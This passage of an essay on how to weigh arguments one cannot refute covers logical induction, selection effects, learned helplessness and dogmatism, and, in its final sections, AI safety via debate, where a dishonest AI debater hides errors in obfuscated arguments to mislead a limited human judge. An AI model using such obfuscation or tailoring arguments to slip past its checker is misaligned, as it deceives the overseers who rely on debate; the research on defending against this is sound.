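Because of the first condition, the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is listing all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If the speaker's remarks keep fitting this hypothesis, the listener's credence in it can rise above 1/2. For each theorem, the listener then has credence above 1/2 that the speaker will eventually state it. Since the speaker is honest, the listener's credence that the theorem is true must also be above 1/2. By the third condition, the listener's credence in every refutable sentence is below 1/2. A program that computed these credences could therefore separate provable sentences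 from refutable ones, which no program can do.

The listener in this argument cannot compute everything the speaker will eventually say, and an honest speaker's future remarks bear on what is true now. The speaker is not especially clever or secretive, and the listener might easily predict the next few remarks. The standard advice about the clever arguer was to update on the fact that the arguer chose to say something. Demski's result suggests that following this advice exactly can be impossible even when the arguer follows a simple rule and never lies.

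Demski labels the result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. He discusses two objections. The first is that nobody is perfectly honest. He replies that the listener only has to give perfect honesty some positive probability, because the listener's credences assuming honesty would then be impossible to compute. A critic could insist that no observation is ever perfect evidence of anything, so the listener should not consider perfect honesty at all. Demski finds this unappealing but admits he has no strong argument against it. The second objection is that a speaker who recites theorems has little to do with ordinary evidence about the world. Demski answers that the proof uses almost no logic, only that a sentence and its negation can't both be likely. He adds that even if the listener considers only much simpler speakers, working out what their remarks imply can take far too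 long.

The first condition seems to me the easiest to give up, and Eisenstat's listener does give it up.

The listener gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the speaker will go on to announce every theorem of arithmetic and nothing that contradicts them. This keeps the listener's credences computable, but it also prevents the listener from ever coming to trust a reliable source of theorems. People don't consider every list that a program could produce either, so the argument does not show that they must be inconsistent. It does count against the idea that a listener could, with enough effort, make full Bayesian allowance for selection.

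### Prices instead of updates

Another solution is to not require the listener to update by Bayes's rule. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's credences as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. Each day, a "deductive process" adds newly proved sentences to a list, and the reasoner publishes new prices.

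Traders try to make money from these prices. A trader may use the whole history of prices, but it must work out its strategy in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It exploits the market if, in the outcomes still possible given the sentences proved so far, its losses stay within a fixed limit while its potential gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof had appeared, make 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

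Only a logically omniscient person can meet the demand of the Dutch Book argument, because a bookmaker can exploit any logical fact that a person doesn't know. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this demand by requiring safety only from bookmakers who compute quickly, and only from unlimited losses. They prove that a program can meet the weaker requirement for any deductive process. Roughly, the program combines more and more of these bookmakers, called traders, into one large trader and each day looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

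The requirement rules out endless trolling. Suppose a troll's choice of proofs made the price of x fall below 40 cents and rise above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy low, sell high and earn at least 20 cents on every swing. Since no trader can do this forever, the price of x must converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every sentence and any order of proofs that a program could produce. They also prove that the limiting prices are fully consistent with one another.

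Unlike Eisenstat's listener, logical inductors can also learn patterns. If a program quickly writes out a sequence of theorems whose proofs take longer and longer to find, the inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof will not appear until much later. A bounded reasoner can therefore have a principled reason to believe mathematics it cannot check. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician Hardy reading Ramanujan's results, which often lacked rigorous proofs. In the analogy, Hardy checks enough of the results to start trusting the rest, including claims whose proofs are far beyond his reach.

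But this trust, like any trust based on a record, can be misplaced in a particular case. The guarantee covers a source whose statements are all theorems. If a source tells the truth a million times and then lies once, a trader who bet against the lie would make a single profit, which the requirement allows. The inductor could thus be badly wrong about the one sentence that matters, much as the committee could be wrong about drug B after ten correct answers to routine questions. Convergence also doesn't protect against a troll with a deadline, because the price may swing widely many times before it settles. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, does not select which questions to work on, and has good properties only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

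Giving up Bayes's rule may also have a drawback. Demski suspected that a reasoner who planned ahead would want its future self to respond to proofs by Bayesian updating, and would change itself to do so if it could. He later doubted parts of that argument and explained in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* where he thought he had gone wrong.

### What carries over to people

None of these theorems describes how people respond to proofs. People's credences are not propositionally coherent, and few people would halve their odds on a conjecture because someone had derived an obscure theorem from it. The theorems also set no limit on how many proofs a troll might need. A mathematician who received a hundred strange consequences of x, and none of not-x, would probably become suspicious long before the end.

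The point that does carry over is that a good argument doesn't always make the arguer irrelevant. If a listener can follow a complete proof of x, it doesn't matter who wrote it or why. But most reasoning about an open question isn't a complete proof. It shows that a claim fits well with some things and poorly with others, and someone chose which of these connections to work out. Even after verifying every step, a listener may still need to know how that person chose.

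Suppose the adviser proves to the hospital committee that, if drug A were at least as good as B, ten surprising statements about the statistics of clinical trials would have to be true. The committee checks the proofs and finds no mistakes. If the ten statements are theorems of statistics, they would also be true if B were better, so the proofs have no bearing on the choice of drug. The committee can test for this by asking whether each statement also follows from the assumption that B is better. If it does, the statement is true either way, and the committee should return to the credence it had before seeing the proof.

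## When you cannot find the flaw

The committee could tell that those proofs were wrong because it knew what to test for. Usually a reader has no such test. She reads an argument carefully, finds nothing wrong, and can't tell whether she has missed something. How much the argument should persuade her depends on how often she misses errors, and on whether the arguer knows which errors she misses.

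### Searching for errors as a test

Like a medical test, her search can miss a flaw that exists or report one that doesn't. Suppose she finds the flaw in 60 per cent of unsound arguments and wrongly thinks she has found one in 5 per cent of sound arguments. She then finds nothing wrong with 95 per cent of sound arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, in favour of soundness. If her credence that the argument is sound was 0.5, it rises to 0.70. Thinking she has found a flaw has a ratio of 0.05/0.6, or 1/12, and lowers her credence from 0.5 to 0.08.

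The hospital committee would have to start with a lower credence that the adviser's argument is sound, because that credence can't exceed its credence that drug B is better, which is 0.3. If it starts at 0.2 and searches for flaws as well as this listener does, finding none raises its credence that the argument is sound to 0.37 and its credence that B is better to 0.45.

These figures assume that nobody chose the argument with the listener in mind. A deceptive arguer might write ten unsound versions, test each on a stand-in for her, such as a colleague with the same training or a program that imitates her, and send one that passes. If she has an independent 0.6 chance of catching each version, she would catch all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. An unsound argument then gets past her with probability 0.994, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.994, or about 0.96, so her failure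 to find a flaw is almost no evidence either way. The ratio is slightly below 1 because she wrongly faults a few sound arguments, while the deceptive arguer has already discarded any version she would fault.

The table shows her credence that an argument is sound after she starts at 0.5 and finds no flaw in it. In both columns, she wrongly faults 5 per cent of sound arguments.

| Unsound versions the arguer can try | If she finds 60% of flaws | If she finds 90% of flaws |
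|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Skill at finding flaws helps, but an arguer can overcome it by trying more versions of an argument. A reader who finds 90 per cent of flaws learns less from an argument that the arguer picked from ten versions than a much weaker reader learns from an argument that nobody picked. With 44 versions, the arguer would have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one past the stronger reader.

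Real attempts are rarely independent. If all ten versions rest on the same mistake and she knows that mistake well, she may catch every one. But an arguer who learns from each failure will do better than one who guesses, and some arguments contain errors that nobody can feasibly find. She also won't usually know whether the arguer is deceptive. If half of the unsound arguments she meets are honest mistakes and half come from arguers with ten attempts, finding no flaw raises her credence that an argument is sound from 0.5 to 0.58.

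Rereading the argument may not help much, because she is likely to miss the same things again. She would do better to show it to someone the arguer did not plan for. If a colleague is as good at finding flaws as she is, makes mistakes independently of hers, and also finds nothing, her credence rises from 0.49 to 0.69.

### Learned helplessness

Alexander argues on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that some arguments should be ignored. His case grew out of reading pseudohistory when he was young, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating. The replies to the rebuttals then made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and he went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

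Alexander escaped by reading other fringe authors, who variously traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they contradicted each other, so at least three of the four had to be wrong, and he had not found the flaw in any of them. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now believes what professors of archaeology believe, and if someone gives him a good argument for a different account of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

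Alexander calls this "the correct Bayesian action" if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones. That is nearly the case for a reader who finds 60 per cent of flaws and faces an arguer with five or ten attempts. It isn't the case if nobody has tailored the argument to her, and she would then be ignoring real evidence if she refused to move from 0.5 to 0.70. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but he thinks that 99 per cent of people should avoid taking ideas seriously 99 per cent of the time. For that to be right, nearly everyone would have to be as bad at judging most arguments as he was at judging Velikovsky's.

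He goes too far when he says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a credence unchanged, and that credence need not be zero. A reader who thought Velikovsky had a one per cent chance of being right should still think so after reading him, but an excavation that supported him could raise that figure.

Convincing arguments for false views can be common even if nobody sets out to deceive, as several people noticed when discussing Alexander's *Epistemic learned helplessness* on LessWrong. If a fringe view has only weak arguments, few sensible people adopt it and hardly anyone hears of it, so the fringe views that readers do meet tend to have arguments that seem strong. Most people who hold the standard view have never looked up the reasons for it. One commenter admits that he could easily lose a debate on plate tectonics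 to someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking, since that person has probably studied the evidence and he hasn't.

Another commenter adds that people who become known as persuadable attract "unsavory characters". If so, a listener's willingness to be persuaded would change which arguments she hears. If she heard nine unsound arguments for every sound one, her credence after finding no flaw would be only 0.21, even if she found 60 per cent of flaws and nobody tailored arguments to her.

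Alexander admits that learned helplessness has drawbacks. It protects whatever people already believe, and he points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He is also glad that some people never become helpless. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong and tell enough people for others to consider it.

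Suppose a senior doctor on the hospital committee has prescribed drug A for twenty years and is 95% confident that B is no better. She is wrong, and the adviser gives her a sound argument for B. If she follows Alexander's rule, she will stay 95% confident, just as she would if she were right and the argument were a trick. She might change her mind later if most experts came to prefer B, but that could happen only if some of them had been willing to listen.

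Stubbornness sometimes works out better. A law student who commented on the essay found the arguments for compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* very convincing. They persuaded almost everyone involved in the case, and the US Supreme Court upheld the practice. Only one justice, Pierce Butler, dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thinks Butler was right about this and wrong about everything else, and that he may just have been lucky.

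### Knowing that an argument must be wrong

A listener who already knows that an argument's conclusion is false might think she can do more than ignore the argument. This leads to the dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke discovered and Gilbert Harman introduced to the literature in 1973. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. If he did, any evidence that he didn't is misleading, so you know that any evidence of his innocence you get in future will be misleading. It seems reasonable to disregard evidence you know is misleading, so you can apparently ignore every alibi and witness from now on.

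Harman answers that new evidence can change what you know. After you hear an alibi for Tom, you may no longer know that he stole the book, and then you no longer know that the alibi is misleading. Suppose your credence in his guilt is 0.98, and an alibi would turn up with probability 0.02 if he is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent. The statement "if an alibi turns up, it will be misleading" is false only if Tom is innocent and an alibi turns up, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008. You can therefore be more than 99 per cent sure of it now, but mainly because you don't expect an alibi. If one does turn up, your credence in his guilt should fall to 0.71, and so should your credence that the alibi is misleading.

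Kripke later pointed out that he had been talking about a resolution made in advance. Someone who knows today that Tom is guilty could decide today never to listen to evidence of his innocence, and would then never hear the alibi that was supposed to destroy her knowledge. Baumann's *Knowledge and Dogmatism* denies that knowledge ever entitles anyone to ignore contrary evidence. If knowledge did entitle people to ignore such evidence, and ignoring it were never acceptable, nobody would know anything.

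Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), is much more sympathetic to dogmatism. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if a listener has spent time on it, finds every step compelling, and has at most a vague hunch about where it goes wrong. For many people, Zeno's arguments that nothing moves and trick proofs that 1 = 0 are apparently flawless. These people still know that things move. Similarly, a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon still knows that he did it, even if he has no idea how they got there.

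Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial questions in politics, religion and science. When he can't find a flaw in an argument against a well-supported belief, he asks whether it would be a greater miracle for the belief to be wrong or for some clever person to have fooled him. He says clever people fool him all the time. He also thinks such cases differ from Tom's, where you weren't expecting an alibi. You should expect clever arguments against any controversial belief, because intelligent people are trying to produce them, so finding one need not change your mind much.

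Fantl makes this precise with Bayes's theorem. If a listener finds misleading arguments flawless about as often as she finds arguments in general flawless, then finding no flaw in this one hardly changes her credence that it is misleading. Fantl concludes that amateurs can sometimes keep their knowledge more easily than experts. Suppose an amateur and an expert are each 95 per cent sure that an argument's conclusion is false, and each finds 95 per cent of arguments with true conclusions flawless. The amateur also finds 90 per cent of misleading arguments flawless, while the expert finds only 10 per cent flawless. If neither finds a flaw in the argument, the amateur's credence that it is misleading stays at about 0.95, but the expert's falls to 0.67.

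Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge. An amateur who can't judge a statistical argument against her view may have been no better at judging the statistics that led her to it. If so, she shouldn't have started at 0.95. Fantl partly allows for this by saying that her knowledge survives only if she is good enough at judging the kind of evidence it rests on. Laypeople can have very strong support for some beliefs, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, without being able to answer every technical objection.

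The senior doctor doesn't know that B is no better, because it isn't true. Fantl's principle therefore doesn't apply to her, but she will think it does. If two amateurs are each 95 per cent sure of opposite conclusions and each hears the other's best argument, the calculation leaves both still about 95 per cent sure. Fantl accepts that people can misapply his principle. He compares it to the rule that it is safe to fire a gun if it is empty, which is true even though someone may wrongly think a gun is empty. He leaves the question of when people know things to other epistemologists, but the doctor needs an answer to it.

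She also cannot rely on the flaws she finds. Fantl warns that people look for flaws in a way that protects what they already believe. If the doctor thinks she sees a flaw in 60 per cent of unsound arguments for B and in 50 per cent of sound ones, thinking she sees one multiplies the odds that the argument is unsound by only 1.2.

Fantl also considers dismissing arguments because they resemble earlier ones that turned out to be wrong. For example, opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to the interests of children, as opponents of interracial marriage had done. He hopes some version of this reasoning works, but points out that opponents of abortion use it too, when they compare the claim that fetuses aren't human to claims people once made about slaves.

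### Leaving the question to experts

Alexander dealt with Velikovsky's arguments by believing the archaeologists. Huemer (2005) defends this policy for ordinary people who want to answer a question that experts have studied. Such a person could adopt the view that most experts hold, which Huemer calls "credulity". She could also form no opinion, or practise "critical thinking" by collecting the arguments on all sides and assessing them herself. Huemer argues that critical thinking leaves her no better off than credulity, and sometimes worse off. She will either end up agreeing with the experts, which makes the effort unnecessary, or disagree with them, in which case she is probably wrong.

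Suppose the side most experts take is right on 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions of some kind, she is right on 65 per cent, and their errors are independent. When she disagrees with the experts, they are right 75 per cent of the time, so she should always take their side, as Huemer says. But when she agrees with them, they are right 91 per cent of the time, so her own assessment should still affect how sure she is, and this might affect what she does. The extra confidence would be a mistake if she had read only the arguments that someone chose for her, because her errors might then depend on what that person wanted her to believe.

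Vaidya (2013) objects that rational assent requires at least a minimal form of critical thinking. Someone who wants to follow the experts has to work out who they are and what most of them believe, perhaps using cues like Goldman's, and an arguer can mislead her about this too. And if the experts all followed Huemer's policy themselves, their agreement would count for as little as that of the guru's followers in Goldman's example. The policy would help the senior doctor if most specialists had already moved to B, but if they had made the same mistake as she had, it would give her another reason to keep making it.

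### Evidence about your own reliability

When Alexander noticed that he had believed several incompatible theories, he learned something about himself but nothing directly about the Bronze Age. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your reasoning is or how good your other evidence is. In an example from David Christensen, a woman solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. She is among the 20 per cent who are immune, but she cannot know this. Suppose she normally gets 99 per cent of these puzzles right and would get 5 per cent right if the drug affected her. Her credence in her answer should fall to 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.24.

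Christensen thinks she should lose confidence even though the facts of the puzzle still entail her answer. Eyal Tal thinks people in such cases should stay as confident as they were. Schwarz, in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* (2022), suggests that the right response depends on who is reasoning. An ideal reasoner who knows that she is ideal would stay certain that 23 times 17 is 391, whatever anyone told her. Real people aren't logically omniscient and shouldn't pretend to be. They should be unsure, for example, about Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Someone who hears that she has probably made a mistake should usually become less sure that the answer is 391. Even an ideal reasoner should become less sure if she has good reason to think that she isn't ideal.

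The philosopher Declan Smithies largely agrees in a comment on the post. He adds that a limited person who tries to meet the ideal standard may end up less rational than one who follows a standard she can reliably meet. Schwarz admits that without a good theory of non-ideal reasoning, it is hard to say how much weight higher-order evidence should have. The calculations here avoid this difficulty only by assuming the error rates.

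Disagreement can also be higher-order evidence. According to Richard Feldman, if someone just as sensible and serious as you disagrees with you, you have no basis for thinking that the mistake is theirs, and both of you should suspend judgment. Such views seem to require people to give up their opinions on almost every controversial question, a worry Adam Elga calls "the problem of spinelessness". He replies that in real disputes people seldom have reason to regard their opponents as equally good judges, since the two sides also disagree about many related questions. But this reply lets the senior doctor dismiss a colleague too easily. If he prefers B, he will probably also disagree with her about which trials to trust and which side effects matter, and she can take each of these disagreements as a sign of his poor judgment.

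The doctor could learn more from a record of how often she has been right. Suppose she finds that only 70 per cent of the medical opinions she held with 95 per cent confidence were true. Her credence that B is better should then rise from 0.05 to about 0.3 before she hears any argument for it. Suppose also that the adviser's argument is sound if and only if B is better, and that she is as good at finding flaws as the listener at the start. Finding no flaw then raises her credence to 0.50, instead of the 0.11 she would have reached from 0.05.

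An arguer can also exploit higher-order evidence. Telling a listener that she is tired, biased or out of date may weaken a correct belief without giving her any evidence against it. Telling her that she is too clever to be fooled may lead her to conclude that an argument is sound because she found no flaw in it. She should therefore estimate how often she is wrong from her own past judgments, not from what the arguer tells her.

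### When resistance is a failure

In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion asks what people are obliged to believe, whereas much of epistemology asks what they are allowed to believe. She argues that the function of our cognitive systems is to generate knowledge, and that they need evidence to do this, much as the respiratory system needs air. On this view, a mind that fails to take in easily available evidence is malfunctioning. She counts a fact as evidence for a claim if you are in a position to know it and it makes the claim more probable for you. A fact you are in a position to know that makes the claim less probable is a "defeater". She holds that people ought to form the beliefs their available evidence supports, unless something defeats it.

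In one of Simion's examples, a detective can't bring himself to believe that his friend the butler committed a murder, even though he has found the butler's fingerprints on the weapon, the butler's gloves covered in blood and a written confession. In another, Neda suspends judgment whenever reliable experts say that vaccines are safe. She thinks that scientists sometimes get it wrong and that she will do her own research. Scientists do make mistakes, but a source that makes mistakes can still be much more likely to call a vaccine safe when the vaccine is safe than when it isn't.

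Simion distinguishes resistance from justified rejection. Someone who rejects an argument because it conflicts with other beliefs they justifiably hold is not malfunctioning. Simion thinks psychologists sometimes miss this difference when they attribute the rejection of expert views to political motives. People in different political groups often start with different beliefs about the question itself, and those beliefs may explain their reactions without any political motive.

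On Simion's definition, whether an argument with no visible flaw is evidence depends on how it reached the listener. If nobody selected the argument and she finds 60 per cent of flaws, finding none makes the conclusion more probable, and ignoring that is a failure. If the arguer tried ten versions first, finding none makes the conclusion no more probable, so she isn't resisting evidence when she ignores it. Someone who treats every argument as though it were Velikovsky's is therefore right in the second case but malfunctioning in the first.

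Simion would judge the senior doctor more harshly than Fantl would. If good evidence for B is easily available and nothing defeats it, the doctor is failing, however certain she feels. But she may not be able to tell that she is failing. Similarly, the detective is extremely thorough and could honestly say he had examined everything at the scene.

### Acting on an argument you can't fault

The committee doesn't have to be certain about B before it decides what to do, and it doesn't have to adopt B just because it thinks B is probably better. Suppose that switching to B would gain one unit if B is better and lose nine if it isn't, compared with staying on A. With a credence of p in B, the committee can expect to gain p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is

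loss if wrong / (loss if wrong + gain if right)

In the rest of this example, B is better if and only if the argument is sound, and the committee starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is. After finding no flaw, the committee raises its credence to 0.70, but it should still expect to lose about two units by switching to B. It can consistently say that the argument is probably right and refuse to act on it.

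The formula can be dangerous if the arguer supplies the numbers. Alexander mentions a man who accepted fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward is worth pursuing even if it is very unlikely. An arguer who claims that the gain would be a million times the loss lowers the threshold to about one in a million. The size of the gain is also a factual claim, and the larger the claimed gain, the less inclined a listener who can't check it should be to believe it.

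Delay gives other people a chance to find the flaw. Suppose independent experts examine the argument for a year, and that they would find the flaw in 80 per cent of unsound arguments and wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound ones. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and the committee's credence rises from 0.70 to 0.92, which is high enough to switch. If a year's delay loses a tenth of the gain from a correct switch, this plan has an expected value of about 0.07 units, compared with zero for never switching. But if the committee's credence had started at 0.49, because the arguer had ten attempts, it would reach only 0.82, and the committee should stay with A.

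Alexander sees medicine as a good example of this kind of patience. Someone once complained to him that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and almost immediately added that 50 to 90 per cent of medical studies are wrong. If those figures are correct, a careful reader who finds 60 per cent of flaws and sees none in a new study should be only roughly 20 to 70 per cent sure of it. But patients can die while doctors wait for more studies, if the new treatment is better. An arguer who says there is no time to wait may be telling the truth, but dishonest arguers have an extra reason to say so, since their arguments are more likely to be refuted if people wait.

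The committee could also start with a smaller step by using B on one ward, watching the patients closely and stopping at the first sign of trouble. If this limited the possible loss to twice the possible gain, the threshold would fall to 2/3, and a credence of 0.70 would be enough. The trial would also provide evidence that the adviser hadn't selected. But stopping a trial doesn't undo the harm to the patients in it. An arguer might also get the committee to approve a series of small steps that it would have rejected as a whole. The committee should therefore decide at the start what result would make it stop.

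The committee could go further and adopt a general rule, for example that it will change its standard drug only after two independent registered trials favour the new one. No choice of words can satisfy a rule that depends only on trial results, even if the arguer has tried ten versions of the argument on a model of the committee. The committee has to adopt the rule before it hears the argument and refuse exceptions, because the case for an exception would be one more argument it couldn't check. The rule will sometimes keep patients on a worse drug for years. Whether this is worth it depends on how often the committee would otherwise fall for a bad argument, and on how much harm that would do.

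Like the resolution in Kripke's paradox, such a rule is a decision made in advance, but it restricts only what the committee does. Its members can still become more confident in B, say so, and ask for the trials. If the senior doctor agreed to the rule when she was sure B would fail, and two trials then favour B, she will have to start prescribing it even if she still can't find the flaw in her reasons for preferring A.

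## Opposing arguers and arguments built to be checked

The hospital committee could invite an adviser from each company and listen to them argue, so that it doesn't have to find every flaw itself. The maker of drug A has good reason to look for flaws in the case for drug B, and it probably employs better statisticians than the committee does.

### When competition informs a listener

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, in cases where the listener can verify what the parties supply. Suppose there were ten trials, five of which favoured B, and the committee takes whatever it sees at face value. After B's adviser shows the five favourable trials, the committee's credence that B is better rises from 0.3 to 0.70. If A's adviser then shows the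 other five, it falls to 0.15, the correct figure for all ten trials. The committee reaches this figure without knowing how many trials there were or considering why anyone chose to show them.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and about what the parties want. For example, a committee that counts every missing trial against B needs to hear only B's adviser. Competition is not generally enough for listeners who lack this knowledge or sophistication, but it can help them if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

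Rivals may both want to hide the same fact. Suppose the two advisers sell drugs B and C, both of which can damage the liver, while drug A can't. Each adviser will point out the other drug's faults except the liver risk, because mentioning it would send the committee back to A. A credulous committee could listen to them argue fiercely without learning about that risk.

Competition also helps less when the listener is short of time. Suppose there were 20 trials and the committee can read only five from each side. If both advisers have that many to show, it will see five trials for B and five against, even if 15 of the 20 favoured B. The committee would see this split 76 per cent of the time if B were better and 99 per cent if it weren't, so its credence that B is better should fall only to 0.25, rather than to the 0.15 it would reach by taking the ten trials at face value.

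### Debate before a limited judge

Suppose B's adviser presents an argument with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. If the committee checks 50 steps at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of finding the error. It would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. If A's adviser knows which step is wrong and points it out, the committee has to check only that one.

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for different answers in front of a human judge, each trying to win. The judge can't assess the whole question, but the debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can assess. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so the systems learn to win by telling the truth.

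The two sides can narrow a dispute over a long calculation by repeatedly halving it. In a calculation of 1,000 steps, the arguer states the result and the figures reached after step 500. An opponent who has done the same calculation can see whether those figures are right. If they are, the error must come later, and if they aren't, there is an error in the first half. The arguer then gives the figures at the midpoint of the disputed half, and the process repeats until one step is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 steps and twenty for a million.

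*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without a fixed list of steps. One AI system writes a large software change, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The author traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes the point where it calls a function from an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the software runs on a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version.

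Debate is related to interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. If the balls look the same to her, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. If she is right all twenty times, he has excellent evidence for a difference he can't see, without having to rely on her honesty.

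In a debate, an opponent helps the judge find the question that exposes a false claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with ideal debaters, a limited judge can decide much harder questions than it could settle by checking a written proof. One such question is whether White can force a win in a complicated board game. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply by Black at every turn. In a debate, one system plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge only has to see who wins. But the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find a winning move if there is one.

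### Errors that nobody can find

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them with an obfuscated argument, an argument known to contain an error that nobody involved can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem after it came up in practical work on debate.

The example uses a number x that is the product of two very large primes. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that x is not prime, but it does not reveal a factor. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers, and the security of RSA encryption relies on this.

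Suppose a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of x. She can do this without being able to find a factor herself. Her honest opponent has run the Miller-Rabin test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which one to challenge. She then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. If x has 600 digits, this can go on for about 600 rounds, and he has almost no chance of ending up at a factor.

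The judge can't simply reject every argument that the opponent is sure contains an error. If x really were prime, a dishonest opponent could still say that one of the ranges contained a factor that was too hard to find, and the judge would see the same debate. The judge will therefore accept some false claims by believing the arguer until someone locates the flaw, or reject some true ones by taking the opponent's word. In this example, the judge could run the Miller-Rabin test instead, but many questions have no comparable test.

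The solution Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024 requires the arguer to write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. An honest debater can then win without solving a much harder problem than the opponent does. But whoever wrote the software change would have to explain how every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. That gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was that nobody had to write out more than a small part of the argument.

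### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. They call the arguer the prover, or Alice, and the opponent the estimator, or Bob. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then produces "yes" with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small starting reward if it matches her answer.
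2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A second random draw picks one of these combinations, using Bob's probabilities, and the combination gives a provisional answer to the question. Alice gains or loses points depending on how this answer compares with Bob's earlier probability, and Bob gets the opposite.
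5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, starting from the probability that Bob has just given it.
6. In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's judgment replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (answer − Bob's earlier probability)

The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direction is 1 if she said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right.

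Suppose a claim is true because two subclaims are both true, but Bob gave the claim a probability of only 0.3, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob now gives each subclaim an independent probability of 0.9, the draw makes the claim true 81 per cent of the time, and Alice gains 0.51 on average before weighting. Bob can avoid this loss by giving each subclaim about 0.55, which is consistent with 0.3 for both. But Alice can then say that 0.55 is too low for one of them, and if a person judges that subclaim next, she gains 0.45. Consistency only postpones Bob's loss, and because later rounds have larger weights, Alice's eventual gain outweighs anything she lost earlier.

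Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0. He says exactly one subclaim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so each has a 0.9 probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by challenging them as a whole. She can't expect to profit from challenging a single one either, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false. If she picks one and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. In the earlier kind of debate, Bob would have lost because he couldn't find the false subclaim.

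Bob could use the same trick against an honest argument. Suppose a claim is true because ten subclaims are all true. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0.3 and says that at most one subclaim is false, with each having a 0.07 chance of being the false one. His error about the claim is 0.7, but his error about any one subclaim is only 0.07, so Alice has much less to win by exposing an error about a subclaim.

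Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. They contrast such delicate arguments with one about whether most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 8 out of 12 do. Overturning 2 of those 8 would remove the majority. If the 2 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. The rewards also use ρ, with each round weighted ρ times as much as the one before.

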